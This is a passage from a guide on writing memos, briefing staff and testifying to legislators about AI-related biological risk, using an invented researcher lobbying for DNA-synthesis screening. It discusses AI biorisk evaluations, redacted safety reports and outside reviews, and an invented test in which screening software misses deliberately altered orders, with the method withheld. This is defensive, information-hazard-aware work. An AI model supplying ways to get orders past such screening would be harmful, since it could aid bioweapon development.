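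Other people's summaries do not change when the original does. In an article on the July note, the political news platform Legis1 stated as fact that nobody had replaced the screening framework, although CRS was uncertain. The claim was true, but CRS had not established it. The article also credited the executive order of May 2025 to the Biden administration, which had left office in January, and dated it to both 5 May and 25 May. Another Legis1 article kept CRS's wording on the two policies but referred to "five competing bills", although the note listed ten bill numbers. A writer who opened the original would have avoided all of these errors in a few minutes.

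A date at the top of the page helps, but it only shows when the document was written. Future of Life Institute's *The Policymaker's Guide to Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is a one-page sheet for new members of the 119th Congress, dated 13 January 2025. It lists President Biden's order on AI, including its standards for DNA screening, among the measures in place. President Trump revoked that order the same month. Staff who kept the sheet for that Congress's two-year term would have had wrong information about the order for nearly the whole term.

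In a memo, each fact that could change should have its own date, as in "a White House policy of 5 November". Before sending anything, the writer should check the status of every bill, whether each policy is still in force and whether a newer trial has appeared. Dates and checks matter even more for a leave-behind, because offices may keep it for months. ARI's handout stated in January that DNA companies "are not required to screen orders". Since November, that sentence has needed a qualification for companies that want federally funded customers.

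### Plain language, numbers, charts and sources

Explaining a technical term in familiar words is not enough if the explanation leaves out why the term matters. The House Science Committee's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*, a one-page summary of H.R. 3029, explains synthetic nucleic acids as "components used in advanced research across academia, industry, and government". A reader learns who uses them, but not what they are or why anyone would screen them. "DNA made to order, which could include dangerous sequences" is shorter and gives the reason for the bill. The page also names a Democratic sponsor and a Republican cosponsor where staff will see them at once, which is worth copying.

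A memo needs very few numbers. Torres's first page has more than ten, including four poll results, and an assistant will probably remember only one, which may not be the one that matters. Dr Okafor's memo uses dates but no statistics, because no one has reliable estimates of the most useful figures, the chance of an attack and the cost for a small supplier. If someone produces a sound estimate of the cost per order, the memo should include it immediately, because it could settle whether the office supports the bill.

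A chart should show something that would take longer to explain in words. NSCEB's *Gene Synthesis Security* (2024) has a good one. It follows an order from the researcher who designs a sequence to the company that receives it, then through checks on the sequence and the customer to a decision to ship or refuse. A reader who knows no biology can see where a law would intervene. For the memo on private buyers, the chart would also need to mark which customers' orders must go through the checks under current policy. Otherwise, readers could think that every order already does.

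The writer should name each source in the sentence or directly below it, in words that still make sense on a printed page. For anything the decision depends on, the writer should read and cite the original, such as the bill or the White House policy. News articles are better for reactions and for finding out that something has changed. An assistant has no time to check fifteen references, so the writer helps more by attaching the two documents that matter and marking the relevant pages.

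### Which caveats to keep

A caveat has to stay if removing it could change the reader's decision. The most important one in the worked memo is the phrase "recipients of federal life-science funding". Without it, a sensible assistant would read that the White House now requires DNA screening and conclude that no bill was needed.

The October 2027 date matters for a similar reason. An office that thought the policy was already in full force might ask a university in its state why it had not complied. The writer also has to acknowledge that screening does not block every route to a dangerous virus. An office that believed screening solved the whole problem might feel free to vote against money for vaccines or hospitals.

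Other qualifications are accurate but would not affect this decision. Under the November policy, for example, suppliers must screen orders of 50 or more nucleotides (the units that make up DNA), and benchtop machines may run offline in limited conditions. A committee aide drafting a bill needs both facts, but Dana Reyes does not need them to decide whether to recommend cosponsorship.

The policy encourages screening of all orders but does not enforce it. The memo can also leave this out, but Dr Okafor should have an answer ready, since an opponent could quote that passage as evidence that the policy already covers private buyers.

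The choice of what to leave out depends on the reader as well as the subject. S. 3741 also covers companies that sell synthesis machines, but the memo omits this to keep the request simple. If one of those companies were in Senator Hale's state, the omission would be serious, because the senator could agree to cosponsor the bill and then get an angry call from an employer nobody had mentioned.

Any caveat that stays in the memo should be next to the claim it limits. An assistant who is short of time may copy a single sentence into the senator's notes and leave out a caveat two paragraphs away. "The White House requires DNA screening for federally funded buyers" is still accurate when copied alone because the limit is part of the sentence. A general warning at the end of the memo that "this summary has limitations" protects the writer a little, but it won't stop the senator from repeating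 a claim without its caveat.

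## Briefing in person and testifying

A good memo can lead to a meeting, where the assistant will ask about what the memo left out. Most published advice on such meetings comes from campaigners who have held many of them. They describe reliably what happens in a meeting, but their results are weak evidence of what works.

### What campaigners' accounts can show

In May and June 2023, Akash Wasil held 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff about the dangers of advanced AI while working for the non-profit Center for AI Safety. He describes them under the name Orpheus in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a dialogue written with hath. Most staff had no fixed view of the subject and were grateful to have basic questions answered. About 10 percent of the offices were considering an AI bill of their own or a major role in someone else's. He counted roughly four staff who cared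 a lot about extinction risk and could help move legislation, and he thinks finding people like them was most of what the trip achieved.

Leticia García Martínez briefs British politicians for ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025), she reports that one in three of the lawmakers she met backed the campaign publicly. Just over a third of them were MPs, a similar share sat in the House of Lords, and the rest came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. By February 2026 she had given 140 introductory briefings, according to her *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*.

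lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* reports that the success rate later rose to about 48.5 percent. By May 2026 ControlAI had 125 signatures and had held more than 160 meetings. Dividing signatures by meetings gives 78 percent, which is too high because some politicians signed without a meeting.

Neither Wasil's campaign nor ControlAI's was mainly about biology, and neither had a comparison group. Politicians who accept a meeting about AI are probably more interested in it than those who don't, and some might have signed without a briefing. The article by lgonza and a co-writer compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and finds that it recruited unusually fast for its size. But those campaigns concerned subjects such as climate change and Palestine, so the comparison can't show what effect the briefings had. The writers also disclose that they belong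 to a group that collaborates with ControlAI. Signing a statement shows support for it but doesn't show that the politician understood the evidence.

Speakers also need to repeat numbers carefully. ControlAI says it has briefed "over 100 US members of Congress and staff". According to lgonza, that means 18 members, plus staff at more than 90 offices. A speaker in a hurry could easily misquote the figure as 100 members of Congress.

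### A staff meeting from the request to the follow-up

Suppose that Dana Reyes, the invented assistant who received Dr Okafor's memo on DNA screening, might agree to a meeting.

**The request.** Wasil sent a short email to staff who covered technology, with a line or two about his organisation and one about what he was working on. Dr Okafor can attach her memo and offer two dates. If nobody answers, she should write again. García Martínez followed up "relentlessly" and reports that nobody got angry. That doesn't prove much, because she also reports that politicians rarely tell visitors what they really think, but a polite second email risks almost nothing.

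**Preparation.** Before each meeting, García Martínez searched Hansard, the record of British parliamentary debates, for what the politician had said about AI. Before meeting Senator Hale, Dr Okafor would check the senator's committees, votes and cosponsored bills, and whether any company in the state sells DNA or synthesis machines. She might also ask the office beforehand what it most wants to know, as in the Congress trial. In *Congressional Briefing Printouts*, Torres keeps a one-page card for his own use during a meeting, separate from the pages he leaves with the office. Dr Okafor's card might hold her request, three dates and the two numbers she is most likely to get wrong.

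**The first minute.** Wasil usually began by asking whether the staff had questions, and they usually wanted him to start. So it is worth having an opening ready:

> "I'm Ruth Okafor, and I study biosecurity at Lakeside University. A new White House policy will require federally funded labs to buy DNA from companies that check their orders. It doesn't cover private buyers, and we'd like Senator Hale to cosponsor a bill that does. I can explain why in five minutes, or we can start with your questions."

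If a vote then calls Reyes away, she already knows what Dr Okafor wants.

García Martínez advises starting an explanation from what the listener already knows and including a point they can repeat in their own words. For screening, that point could be that a dangerous design on a computer harms nobody until someone makes it. She also shows politicians a list of famous scientists and company heads who have warned about AI, because politicians give little weight to a stranger's own claim. Dr Okafor could do the same with the June open letter, though a famous name did not make the argument more persuasive in the nutrition trial.

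**Questions** should take up most of the meeting. Staff asked Wasil how to regulate without stifling innovation or losing to China, and some asked about deepfakes, which he had not come to discuss. A briefer can usually handle a question on another subject with one sentence and an offer to find the right expert.

**The ask.** One parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez halfway through an explanation to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" She now mentions the next step earlier. An assistant can rarely commit a senator on the spot, so Dr Okafor should ask what Reyes would need to recommend cosponsorship, then wait for the answer. Many staff asked Wasil for draft legislation, and he wished he had brought some and had a one-page summary from the first day. A bill on screening already exists, so Dr Okafor should bring the list of corrections to its text.

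**The follow-up.** Dr Okafor should write the same day with the answers she promised and the date of the next step. Wasil wrote to everyone he had met and sent a personal message after the best meetings. An introduction to a colleague, a further question, or a draft that the office wants checked is a better sign of how a meeting went than thanks and compliments, which reveal little.

Two people attended most of García Martínez's meetings, so one could listen and take notes while the other talked. She also recommends wearing a suit and carrying a sensible bag. She once saw a visitor held up at security because of a can of chickpeas, which made him late for his meeting.

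### Group and closed briefings

A group briefing is better for teaching than for making policy requests. The Hoover Institution ran a half-day biosecurity "boot camp" for 20 congressional staff from both parties, with nearly a dozen speakers giving short talks and joining panels. Drew Endy and his colleagues discussed their policy recommendations in a dozen separate meetings on the same trip. Separating the two makes sense because 20 people from different offices can't all act on one request. Few staff will admit in front of the others that they don't know what a benchmark is, so a speaker should define every term without waiting to be asked.

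The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Avoiding a Cautionary Tale* describes a bipartisan forum for congressional offices that held more than 20 sessions in three years. A researcher who can't get a meeting with one office may find it easier to join a panel at a forum like this.

The host also matters. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders was planning both a bipartisan briefing on the "extraordinary dangers" of AI and a bill to ban the development of superintelligence, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Listeners at such an event may assume every speaker supports the host's bill. A biologist there to discuss DNA orders should say at the start which proposals they support.

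In a closed briefing, without press or public, members can ask basic questions and admit doubts. The speaker should find out beforehand who will attend, whether anyone may quote them and whether the slides will stay in the room. The law limits who can attend a classified briefing and what they can repeat, but at an unclassified closed briefing the speaker depends on the discretion of everyone present, so it is safest to say nothing that would be harmful or embarrassing in a newspaper.

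A speaker's most important sentence should come first and make sense alone, because it may be quoted without the rest. At a low-profile House roundtable in April 2026, members asked the law professor Spencer Overton whether AI companies were good actors. SecurityWeek quotes him as answering that their incentives "are really what they should be". He then said that voters look to legislators for protection, not to companies. Quoting only the first part would make him sound like a defender of the industry.

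### What a hearing adds

Testimony at a congressional hearing goes on the public record. Witnesses submit a written statement, usually a day or more ahead, then summarise it aloud in about five minutes. In the House, each member normally gets five minutes for questions, including the witness's answers. A two-minute answer therefore takes up much of the member's turn, and members often interrupt.

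Written questions, called questions for the record, can arrive weeks after a hearing. The U.S. House of Representatives printed them as an appendix to the record of one biosecurity hearing. The questions let witnesses give careful answers with sources, so witnesses should keep some time free after the hearing.

The majority party chooses most of the witnesses, and the minority usually gets at least one. The record of a U.S. House of Representatives hearing on AI lists one expert as "Minority Witness". A researcher should ask who is inviting them and why, and also offer to talk to the other party's staff. Some chairs swear witnesses in, as the transcript in Tech Policy Press' *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* shows.

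House rules in the current Congress require witnesses from outside government to submit a CV and a disclosure form, which the committee publishes. Witnesses must list any federal grants, federal contracts and foreign government payments related to the hearing that they or the organisation they represent received in the past 36 months. They must also disclose whether they are a director, officer or adviser of an organisation with an interest in the subject. The next House will adopt its own rules in January 2027, and Senate committees set their own requirements, so a witness should ask the committee clerk for the current requirements.

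The House's funding question does not cover grants from private foundations or companies, so a researcher whose laboratory receives money from an AI company could fill in the form correctly without mentioning it. They should still disclose the funding in their written statement, because a hostile member may already know about it.

### One testimony in detail

At the December 2025 House hearing on AI and biology, members also raised pandemic defences and health insurance, which would have badly surprised a witness who had prepared only for questions about AI. The chairman, a physician, praised AI's promise for medicine and asked whether safeguards were adequate, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. But the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, Clarke (2025), used her *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery* to accuse the administration of destroying the country's defences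 against pandemics. Pallone (2025), in his *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*, began with health insurance and said he could not "play along".

Pannu, a physician at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, opened her written statement with what AI could do for health and then turned to a "narrow set" of risks. She introduced herself as someone who had treated patients during the COVID-19 pandemic and developed diagnostic tools at Google, which gave her reasons to value both precautions and the technology. She also stated that the opinions were her own. Some of this is the centre's house style, as its earlier testimony on AI in health care, *Avoiding a Cautionary Tale*, has an almost identical sentence about guarding against AI's harms while keeping its benefits.

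Her recommendations come next, before any science. She asked Congress to:

- give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, the authority to define which biological models pose risks to society
- fund CAISI to track what chatbots, AI agents and laboratory robots can do in biology
- have OSTP create a framework for controlling access to the most dangerous biological data
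- make sure that a review of biosafety rules at the National Institutes of Health covers AI-designed agents and toxins
- pass a law on gene synthesis.

Each item names an actor and a task, so a committee aide could begin work from the list alone. But five requests are a lot, and the body of the statement adds at least half a dozen more, including support for a biological data bill and investment in defensive uses of AI. None has a cost estimate, although several would need money. The request that best suited an oversight subcommittee needed no new law, but it is hard to find. On the tenth page, Pannu pointed out that the White House's new screening framework was long overdue and that the subcommittee could call for its release. The framework did not appear until eleven months later.

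She mostly handles uncertainty well. She wrote that biological models have "significant performance limitations", that reasoning models did not yet outperform experts on one difficult test, and that nobody had agreed which capabilities were dangerous. She attributed her list of worrying things that current models can do to the developers and outside researchers who reported them. She also used the word "narrow" half a dozen times, which answers in advance the objection that regulation would hold back useful research.

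Pannu made one slip. She first wrote that some information from chatbots "could potentially enable" an attacker, but two sentences later she wrote that uplift "increases the number of users capable of carrying out a bioweapons attack". She probably meant this as a definition, but a member could read it aloud as a finding. Writing "uplift would increase" would have prevented that. She also gave no probabilities, which is defensible because no good estimate existed. But she used "could" and "may" so often that readers can't tell a remote possibility from a likely one. Active Site had not yet published its trial, so she had no large wet-lab result to cite.

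Reading the whole statement aloud would take roughly half an hour. A witness with five minutes has about 650 words, enough for one request, the best evidence for it and its main limit. For that subcommittee, the oral version could have begun:

> "The White House was due to publish new rules on DNA screening in August. It has not done so, and companies do not know what to prepare for. This subcommittee can ask the White House for a publication date."

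### Stating a result and its limit aloud

Listeners can't go back to check a footnote, so a speaker should state a result's limits immediately. In an October 2026 episode of the RAND podcast *Policy Minded*, for example, host Deanna Lee said that AI models could design entirely new viruses, then began her next sentence by explaining that these were "viruses that infect bacteria, not humans". She called the result a warning sign only after that. Someone who stopped listening after two sentences would still have an accurate idea of the experiment.

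When Lee asked her guest, Steph Guerra, to describe a worst case that AI might enable, Guerra cited the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed an estimated 50 to 100 million people, as well as the Black Death and smallpox. These examples make the scale easy to imagine, but all three were natural, so they don't show how likely it is that someone could cause such an event with AI. In a briefing, it would help to add, "That is how bad a pandemic can be, and nobody has a good estimate of how much AI changes the odds."

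### Five hard questions

**"Can a chatbot build a bioweapon today?"** This question treats the chatbot as the attacker, so the answer has to bring the person back in:

> "Not by itself, because it can't make anything physical. The risk depends on how much it helps someone who is trying. In a 2025 trial, beginners with AI finished lab tasks about as often as beginners with only the internet, but the trial was too small to rule out a real advantage. Newer models may help more."

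If someone asks whether a chatbot can build a biological weapon, "not by itself" is a better answer than "no", because an aide may write down only the first few words and miss a qualification that comes later. "Not yet" would be unsound because it predicts that a chatbot will eventually build one. Quoting a benchmark score would also be unsound, since the score doesn't measure whether a chatbot can build a weapon.

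**"Is this hype?"** When politicians suggest that company heads exaggerate the danger to attract investors, García Martínez points out that independent scientists have given similar warnings, and that some employees were willing to give up a fortune in shares to speak out. On biology, a speaker could add that academics and officials joined industry experts at a 2025 meeting on the risks, which Mount (2026) describes in *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks*. These are fair replies to a question about motives. But sincere people can be wrong, so "no, even the people building it are frightened" is a poor answer to a question about evidence. A better one concedes what is true:

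> "Some of it is. Headlines have described a written test as lab work. But the case for checking DNA orders is older than chatbots, and it would still hold if the next trial found that AI didn't help."

**"Won't this just help China?"** The tempting reply is that safety and innovation always go together, which nobody in the room will believe. The speaker should admit the cost and explain what the bill covers:

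> "Screening would cost American suppliers money, and we don't have a good figure for the small ones. The Senate bill would also cover foreign companies selling to American buyers, so they couldn't undercut ours here by skipping the checks. It wouldn't affect a Chinese company selling in China."

**"Haven't this administration's cuts left us defenceless?"** After opening statements like those of Clarke and Pallone, a witness should expect something similar. Agreeing enthusiastically would turn the witness into a party spokesman, and "I can't comment on politics" would waste a reasonable question. The witness can answer the part they know about:

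> "Screening makes it harder to get the materials for a dangerous virus. It does nothing once people are ill, so we need to detect and treat outbreaks as well. I haven't studied the effect of these particular cuts."

The reply should be the same if the other party asks the question with the opposite slant. García Martínez warns that people notice when a message changes with the audience.

**"Could the model that came out last week do this?"** Suppose that the speaker has not read the company's safety tests. A guess such as "probably, since each one is better than the last" would sound like expertise, and the assistant would have no way to tell the difference. The honest answer is short and includes a deadline:

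> "I don't know, because I haven't read the tests for that model. By Thursday I'll send you what the company tested and whether anyone outside it has checked."

García Martínez argues that politicians trust competence more than confidence, and that competence includes admitting when a question is outside one's field. It also includes knowing the details that a specialist should know. An expert on screening who doesn't know whether the November policy covers private buyers will get little credit for admitting it.

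### Correcting a mistake

Everyone who does this often will eventually get a number wrong. After a meeting, the speaker should email the correction the same day, with the wrong statement and the right one side by side:

> "On Tuesday I told you that an AI model scored 94 percent on a virology test. That was wrong. The model did better than 94 percent of the experts who took the test, and its own score was 43.8 percent. This does not change our request on DNA screening. Please tell anyone who has the earlier figure."

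The sentence about the request saves the assistant from working out whether the error matters. If it does, the speaker should say so and change the request. If the senator is about to use the number in public, a phone call is better than an email.

After a hearing, witnesses can usually review the transcript, but House rules allow them to fix only technical, grammatical and typographical errors, not to replace a wrong answer. A witness who has made a factual mistake should write to the committee's staff on both sides, identify the passage and ask them to put the letter in the record. The witness should do this without waiting for the written questions, because members may repeat the error first. An honest mistake under oath is not perjury, but knowingly leaving a false answer in place can seriously damage a witness's reputation.

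### When a request counts as lobbying

Two separate sets of federal rules may apply to a researcher in the United States, and they define lobbying differently.

The first is the tax law that limits lobbying by charities, which include most private universities and research non-profits. If Dr Okafor asks Senator Hale to cosponsor a screening bill as part of her job, her university is lobbying. Asking OSTP to change the November policy isn't lobbying under this law, because the policy is not legislation.

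Charities can choose to have the tax authorities judge their lobbying by a spending formula. The limit is 20 percent of the first $500,000 they spend on their mission each year and 15 percent of the next $500,000, with lower rates above that. A charity that spends $1 million on its mission could spend $175,000 on lobbying ($100,000 + $75,000). Otherwise, a charity must meet the much vaguer requirement that lobbying not become a "substantial part" of its work. Private foundations face far stricter limits, and federal grant money generally can't pay for lobbying at all, so researchers need to know which funds are paying for a trip to Washington.

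Invited testimony can be exempt because tax law makes an exception for technical advice that a committee or other government body requests in writing. An informal request for advice from one senator's assistant doesn't qualify. A witness who plans to endorse a bill should get the committee's invitation in writing and keep it.

The second set of rules is the Lobbying Disclosure Act, which requires registration and public reports but doesn't limit the amount of lobbying. In general, an organisation whose own staff lobby must register if it spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter and at least one employee makes more than one lobbying contact and spends at least a fifth of their working time on lobbying. A professor who visits Congress twice a year will rarely meet that test, but a full-time policy director may. The Act also covers contacts with senior officials about executive policy,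 so a request to OSTP can count as lobbying under it even though it doesn't for tax purposes. Testimony to a committee does not count.

State lobbying laws differ, and public universities often have their own rules. A researcher should check with the university's government relations office before sending a memo like Dr Okafor's, and bring the exact wording of the request. Researchers can also lobby as private citizens, on their own time and with their own money, if they make clear they are not speaking for their employer.

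## Deciding which biological details to leave out

Some of the technical details that would make a briefer sound credible are information hazards, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for true information whose spread could cause harm or help someone cause it. Almost any fact about biology could help somebody do harm. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) therefore concentrates on facts that someone could misuse, with little or no modification, to threaten public health, farming, the environment or national security on a large scale.

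Policy documents often reach more people than their writers expect. An assistant forwards a memo to colleagues, or a committee posts a witness's statement online, where anyone can find it years later. These documents also collect scattered facts in one place, which can help someone with bad intentions even though each fact may already have been public. A researcher who reads thirty papers, picks out the three that matter and explains them in plain English has done work that a beginner might not manage alone.

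Al-Qaeda used published science in its anthrax programme, which never led to an attack. Atanda and colleagues describe how it set up a basic laboratory after its deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, had studied Western medical publications. Warnings can also do harm, even without technical detail. In a 1999 email, al-Zawahiri wrote that al-Qaeda had only become aware of biological weapons because its enemies kept saying how simple they were to make. Writing "Anyone with a chatbot could now do this" is therefore bad for security, and the evidence doesn't support the claim.

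### How one research centre decides what to publish

Atanda and colleagues wrote their framework for RAND's Meselson Center, which studies biological threats. Before the centre approves a project, the lead researcher fills in a short form on whether the work might produce hazardous information, who could exploit it and how severe the harm might be. The form also covers the information's benefits, including those that would be lost by restricting it. The researcher fills in a longer form within eight weeks of the project's start and repeats both forms before publication. Managers make the decisions and can call in a panel of internal and outside experts for hard cases.

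The answers produce two scores from 1 to 5, one for the likelihood of harm and one for its consequences. Together the scores place the project in one of four groups:

| Risk group | Usual outcome |
|---|---|
| Low | Do the research, with no restrictions |
| Intermediate | Do the research, but publish without hazardous parts such as methods or sensitive data |
| High | Do the research, but share the results only with people who need to know |
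| Critical | Do not do the research |

The likelihood score is even less suited to rare catastrophes than the American intelligence scale it comes from, because it combines that scale's two lowest bands into a single band for everything up to 20 percent. Atanda and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend more careful judgement for unlikely but very severe harms. Their paper has not been peer reviewed. The team tested the questions on invented scenarios and RAND's own projects. These tests can show that the forms are usable, but not that they prevent misuse.

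### Five questions for a memo

Nobody needs 26 questions to check a two-page memo. A writer can adapt the same reasoning into five:

1. What does the reader need to know to make the decision? An assistant considering a screening bill needs to know that checks can miss dangerous orders, but not how to get an order past them. If a detail would not affect the decision, the writer can cut it and skip the other questions.
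2. What would the detail add for someone who meant harm? It might give them an idea, save them months of work or tell them which approach fails. A writer without biological training may not recognise this and should ask one specialist, preferably by phone.
3. Is the information already public, and has anyone already assembled it? "It's on the internet" answers only the first half.
4. Who will see it? The safest assumption is that everyone will. One expert whom the RAND team consulted warned that it is very difficult to control information after giving it to the government, even on a "need-to-know" basis.
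5. Should the writer pause, limit or modify the disclosure? Pausing means waiting until someone has fixed the weakness. Limiting means telling only the people who can fix it. Modifying means making the sentence more general.

If the answers are unclear, it is better to wait a day and ask someone, because a writer can always add a detail later but can rarely take one back.

### Making a sentence more general

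Suppose that Dr Okafor, the invented researcher, has tested some DNA-screening software using harmless sequences. The companies, the software and the results are invented too. Her first draft reads:

> "We altered our 40 test orders by the method in Appendix B. In May, ScreenSure 4, the software that Northway DNA uses, let 12 of them through."

A senator would learn from this that screening can fail. Someone with bad intentions would learn which company to order from and where to find the method. The method and the appendix should go first:

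> "In May, ScreenSure 4, the software that Northway DNA uses, let through 12 of our 40 test orders."

The sentence still names a target. Northway and the software's maker need to hear about the fault immediately, but the senator does not need their names to decide on a national rule.

> "In May, one company's screening software let through 12 of 40 test orders that it should have stopped."

This version is safer but less accurate. Dr Okafor had altered the orders to make them hard to recognise, and without that fact the software seems to miss almost a third of ordinary dangerous orders. She can restore the limit without describing the method, and add the fact that makes the result relevant to policy:

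> "In a May test, one company's screening software missed 12 of 40 deliberately difficult orders. The White House policy of 5 November does not require testing for suppliers that sell only to private buyers."

Cutting further would leave only "screening has vulnerabilities", which could mean anything from a minor fault to complete failure and gives the senator no reason to act. The writer should stop when removing another detail would weaken the case for the decision.

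Readers can still learn the omitted details from other parts of the document. If Dr Okafor thanks Northway in the acknowledgements, readers will guess which company she tested. A footnote linking to her full paper would give them the method, and tracked changes left in the file might too.

### The bird-flu papers

In 2011, scientists in the United States and the Netherlands independently engineered versions of the H5N1 bird-flu virus that could spread through the air between laboratory mammals. That December, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals Nature and Science publish the teams' general conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. The board thought that the conclusions were enough to warn health officials and that the details might help someone cause a pandemic.

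Flu researchers announced a voluntary pause in this kind of work in January 2012. In February, experts at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The board then examined revised versions and changed its advice in March, unanimously for one paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the other. It concluded that the revised papers would not immediately enable misuse and that the information could help countries watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

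The board's first recommendation required a system for giving the missing details to scientists and health officials with a good reason to see them, and no working system existed. Since 1985, US policy has also been to leave federally funded research unrestricted unless the government classifies it or a law provides otherwise. The argument also started too late, after the teams had finished the experiments and written the papers. This is a good reason to follow the RAND practice of asking about hazards before a project begins.

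Researchers today can't count on the board for help. Atanda and colleagues cite an argument that officials have rarely consulted it on complex experiments and that it has given no such help since the bird-flu dispute.

### The warning about mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in Science about mirror bacteria, which do not exist yet but would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. The scientists feared that such bacteria could escape the defences of people, animals and plants and spread widely. They released a technical report of about 300 pages with the warning, and recommended that nobody make mirror bacteria and that funders not support attempts to make them.

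The case for publishing was stronger than in the bird-flu dispute. The scientists thought that making mirror bacteria was at least a decade away, so the warning gave an attacker little immediate help. A private letter could not have reached everyone who needed to hear it, because they worked in many laboratories and funding bodies. Scientists can also abandon a line of research much more easily before their careers depend on it. Some of those who signed the warning had been working towards mirror cells and stopped.

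The warning led to international meetings in 2025 on which research to restrict. Some scientists who study mirror-image molecules worried that restrictions would hold back useful work, including work on medicines. They could argue with the analysis because it was public. But a patient, well-funded government could also read it and decide that the idea was worth pursuing, and nobody can withdraw the warning now.

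### An outside review of a redacted report

AI companies also remove details from documents about biological risk. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic says the internal version contains company secrets, information that could help attackers, and unfinished analysis.

Anthropic let SecureBio, a biosecurity group, review the unredacted section on chemical and biological risk in its February 2026 Risk Report, and SecureBio published its results. SecureBio called the review "the first of its kind", according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*. The public could then read an outside judgement of the evidence while the sensitive parts stayed private.

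A reviewer with this kind of access can still disagree with the company. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* drew on non-public material about a different danger, AI systems automating research. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe was very low. METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix explaining the differences.

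Outside review of biological risk has not become routine. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examines Anthropic's safety tests for a later model. It agrees that the model probably falls below the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. But it finds no sign that Anthropic asked outsiders to check this, although the company gave them a near-final version to assess for several other risks.

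The post also identifies a possible flaw using only public information. It estimates that human participants had two to ten times the model's resources on one design task, so the model's score may understate its ability. Anthropic had published the time limits and computing budget, which made the estimate possible. A writer who leaves out biological details can safely keep facts like these, because they are valuable to critics and almost useless to attackers.

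### What secrecy costs

Withholding details makes mistakes harder to find. Gary Marcus could challenge OpenAI's 2024 study because the company had published the footnote he objected to. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* argues that benchmarks are the only biological tests in developers' reports that outsiders can clearly interpret, because example questions are usually available. Readers have too little information about the other tests to know what the results mean.

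Even a detailed disclosure can leave readers relying on the company's own checks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic used one of its own models to search the chats for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic attributed all but 62 to its own teams or to deliberate safety testing, and staff who read those 62 found no clearly concerning misuse. The figures show how the company reached its conclusion, but outsiders cannot check whether the model missed harmful content or whether the staff judged the transcripts correctly.

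Secrecy also gives an advantage to people who already have access. An expert can end an argument by claiming that the evidence is too dangerous to share, and a critic from a small university has no way to reply. The claim may be true, but listeners have to trust the speaker's status. Companies are also tempted to redact trade secrets and embarrassing results, because readers can't tell those redactions from ones made for safety.

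Such suspicions can turn people against the whole subject. *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a hostile blog post, accuses the company of making strong claims about biological risk with "poor public evidence of biological competence" and warns that these claims could lead to heavy-handed regulation. The tone is unfair in places, but a legislator could reasonably raise the same concern about evidence.

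Review may also lead writers to remove too much. At an event covered by the National Academies, James Diggans of the DNA company Twist Bioscience described the review of a report on a pilot project with Microsoft. He said reviewers' opinions varied widely with their tolerance for risk, and the most cautious could have outsized influence because the writers kept removing information until everyone was satisfied. Specialists also disagree about how much to share in general. Among the eleven whose views appear in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers*, one favours sharing information more widely, if responsibly, and another would make it public only when absolutely necessary.

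### Letting someone check what the public cannot see

An independent reviewer is probably the best answer to these objections, if the reviewer can see all the evidence, ask further questions and publish any disagreement. Independence is hard to find in such a small field. In *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026), SecureBio reports that it licensed tests to several leading AI companies and carried out major evaluation projects with them. A memo that cites SecureBio's review of Anthropic should mention this work, although it doesn't make the review wrong and gives SecureBio the expertise to do it. Developers also mostly choose whether to invite a reviewer, so the least careful company may go unchecked.

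A closed annex is a separate document containing the sensitive details, for officials who can act on them. The main memo has to make sense without the annex, since most readers will never see it. The annex's security depends on the office that holds it, and its readers may lack the training to spot a mistake. Documents sent to a federal agency can also be subject to freedom of information requests, so before sending an annex, a writer should ask how the agency will protect it.

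Graded access gives people different amounts of detail depending on what they need. In Dr Okafor's case, the public would get the test result and its conditions, NIST would also learn which software failed, and the software's maker would get the full method. In testimony to Congress, Pannu proposed controlled access for the most dangerous biological data, and she also co-wrote *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026). The difficulty is deciding who qualifies. Large institutions will usually find it easier to prove they can be trusted, which brings back the problem of favouring insiders. The bird-flu dispute also suggests that the system needs to be designed before a paper is waiting for publication.

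Dr Okafor can tell the senator what is missing and who has checked it:

> "We have left out our method and the supplier's name. NIST and the software's maker have both. A scientist outside our project has seen the full results and agrees with our conclusion."

If no outsider has checked the results, she should say so instead. She could also leave out the test, because her request that Congress cover private buyers is based on a gap in the November policy that anyone can verify.

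## Writing samples, practice and the use of AI in drafting

Researchers who want a job writing for officials usually have to prove first that they can do it. Fellowships and think tanks ask for a writing sample, a timed test or both. A sample shows the best an applicant can do on a familiar subject with plenty of time and perhaps some help, while a test shows how well they write alone, by a deadline, on a subject the employer chose.

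### What selectors ask for

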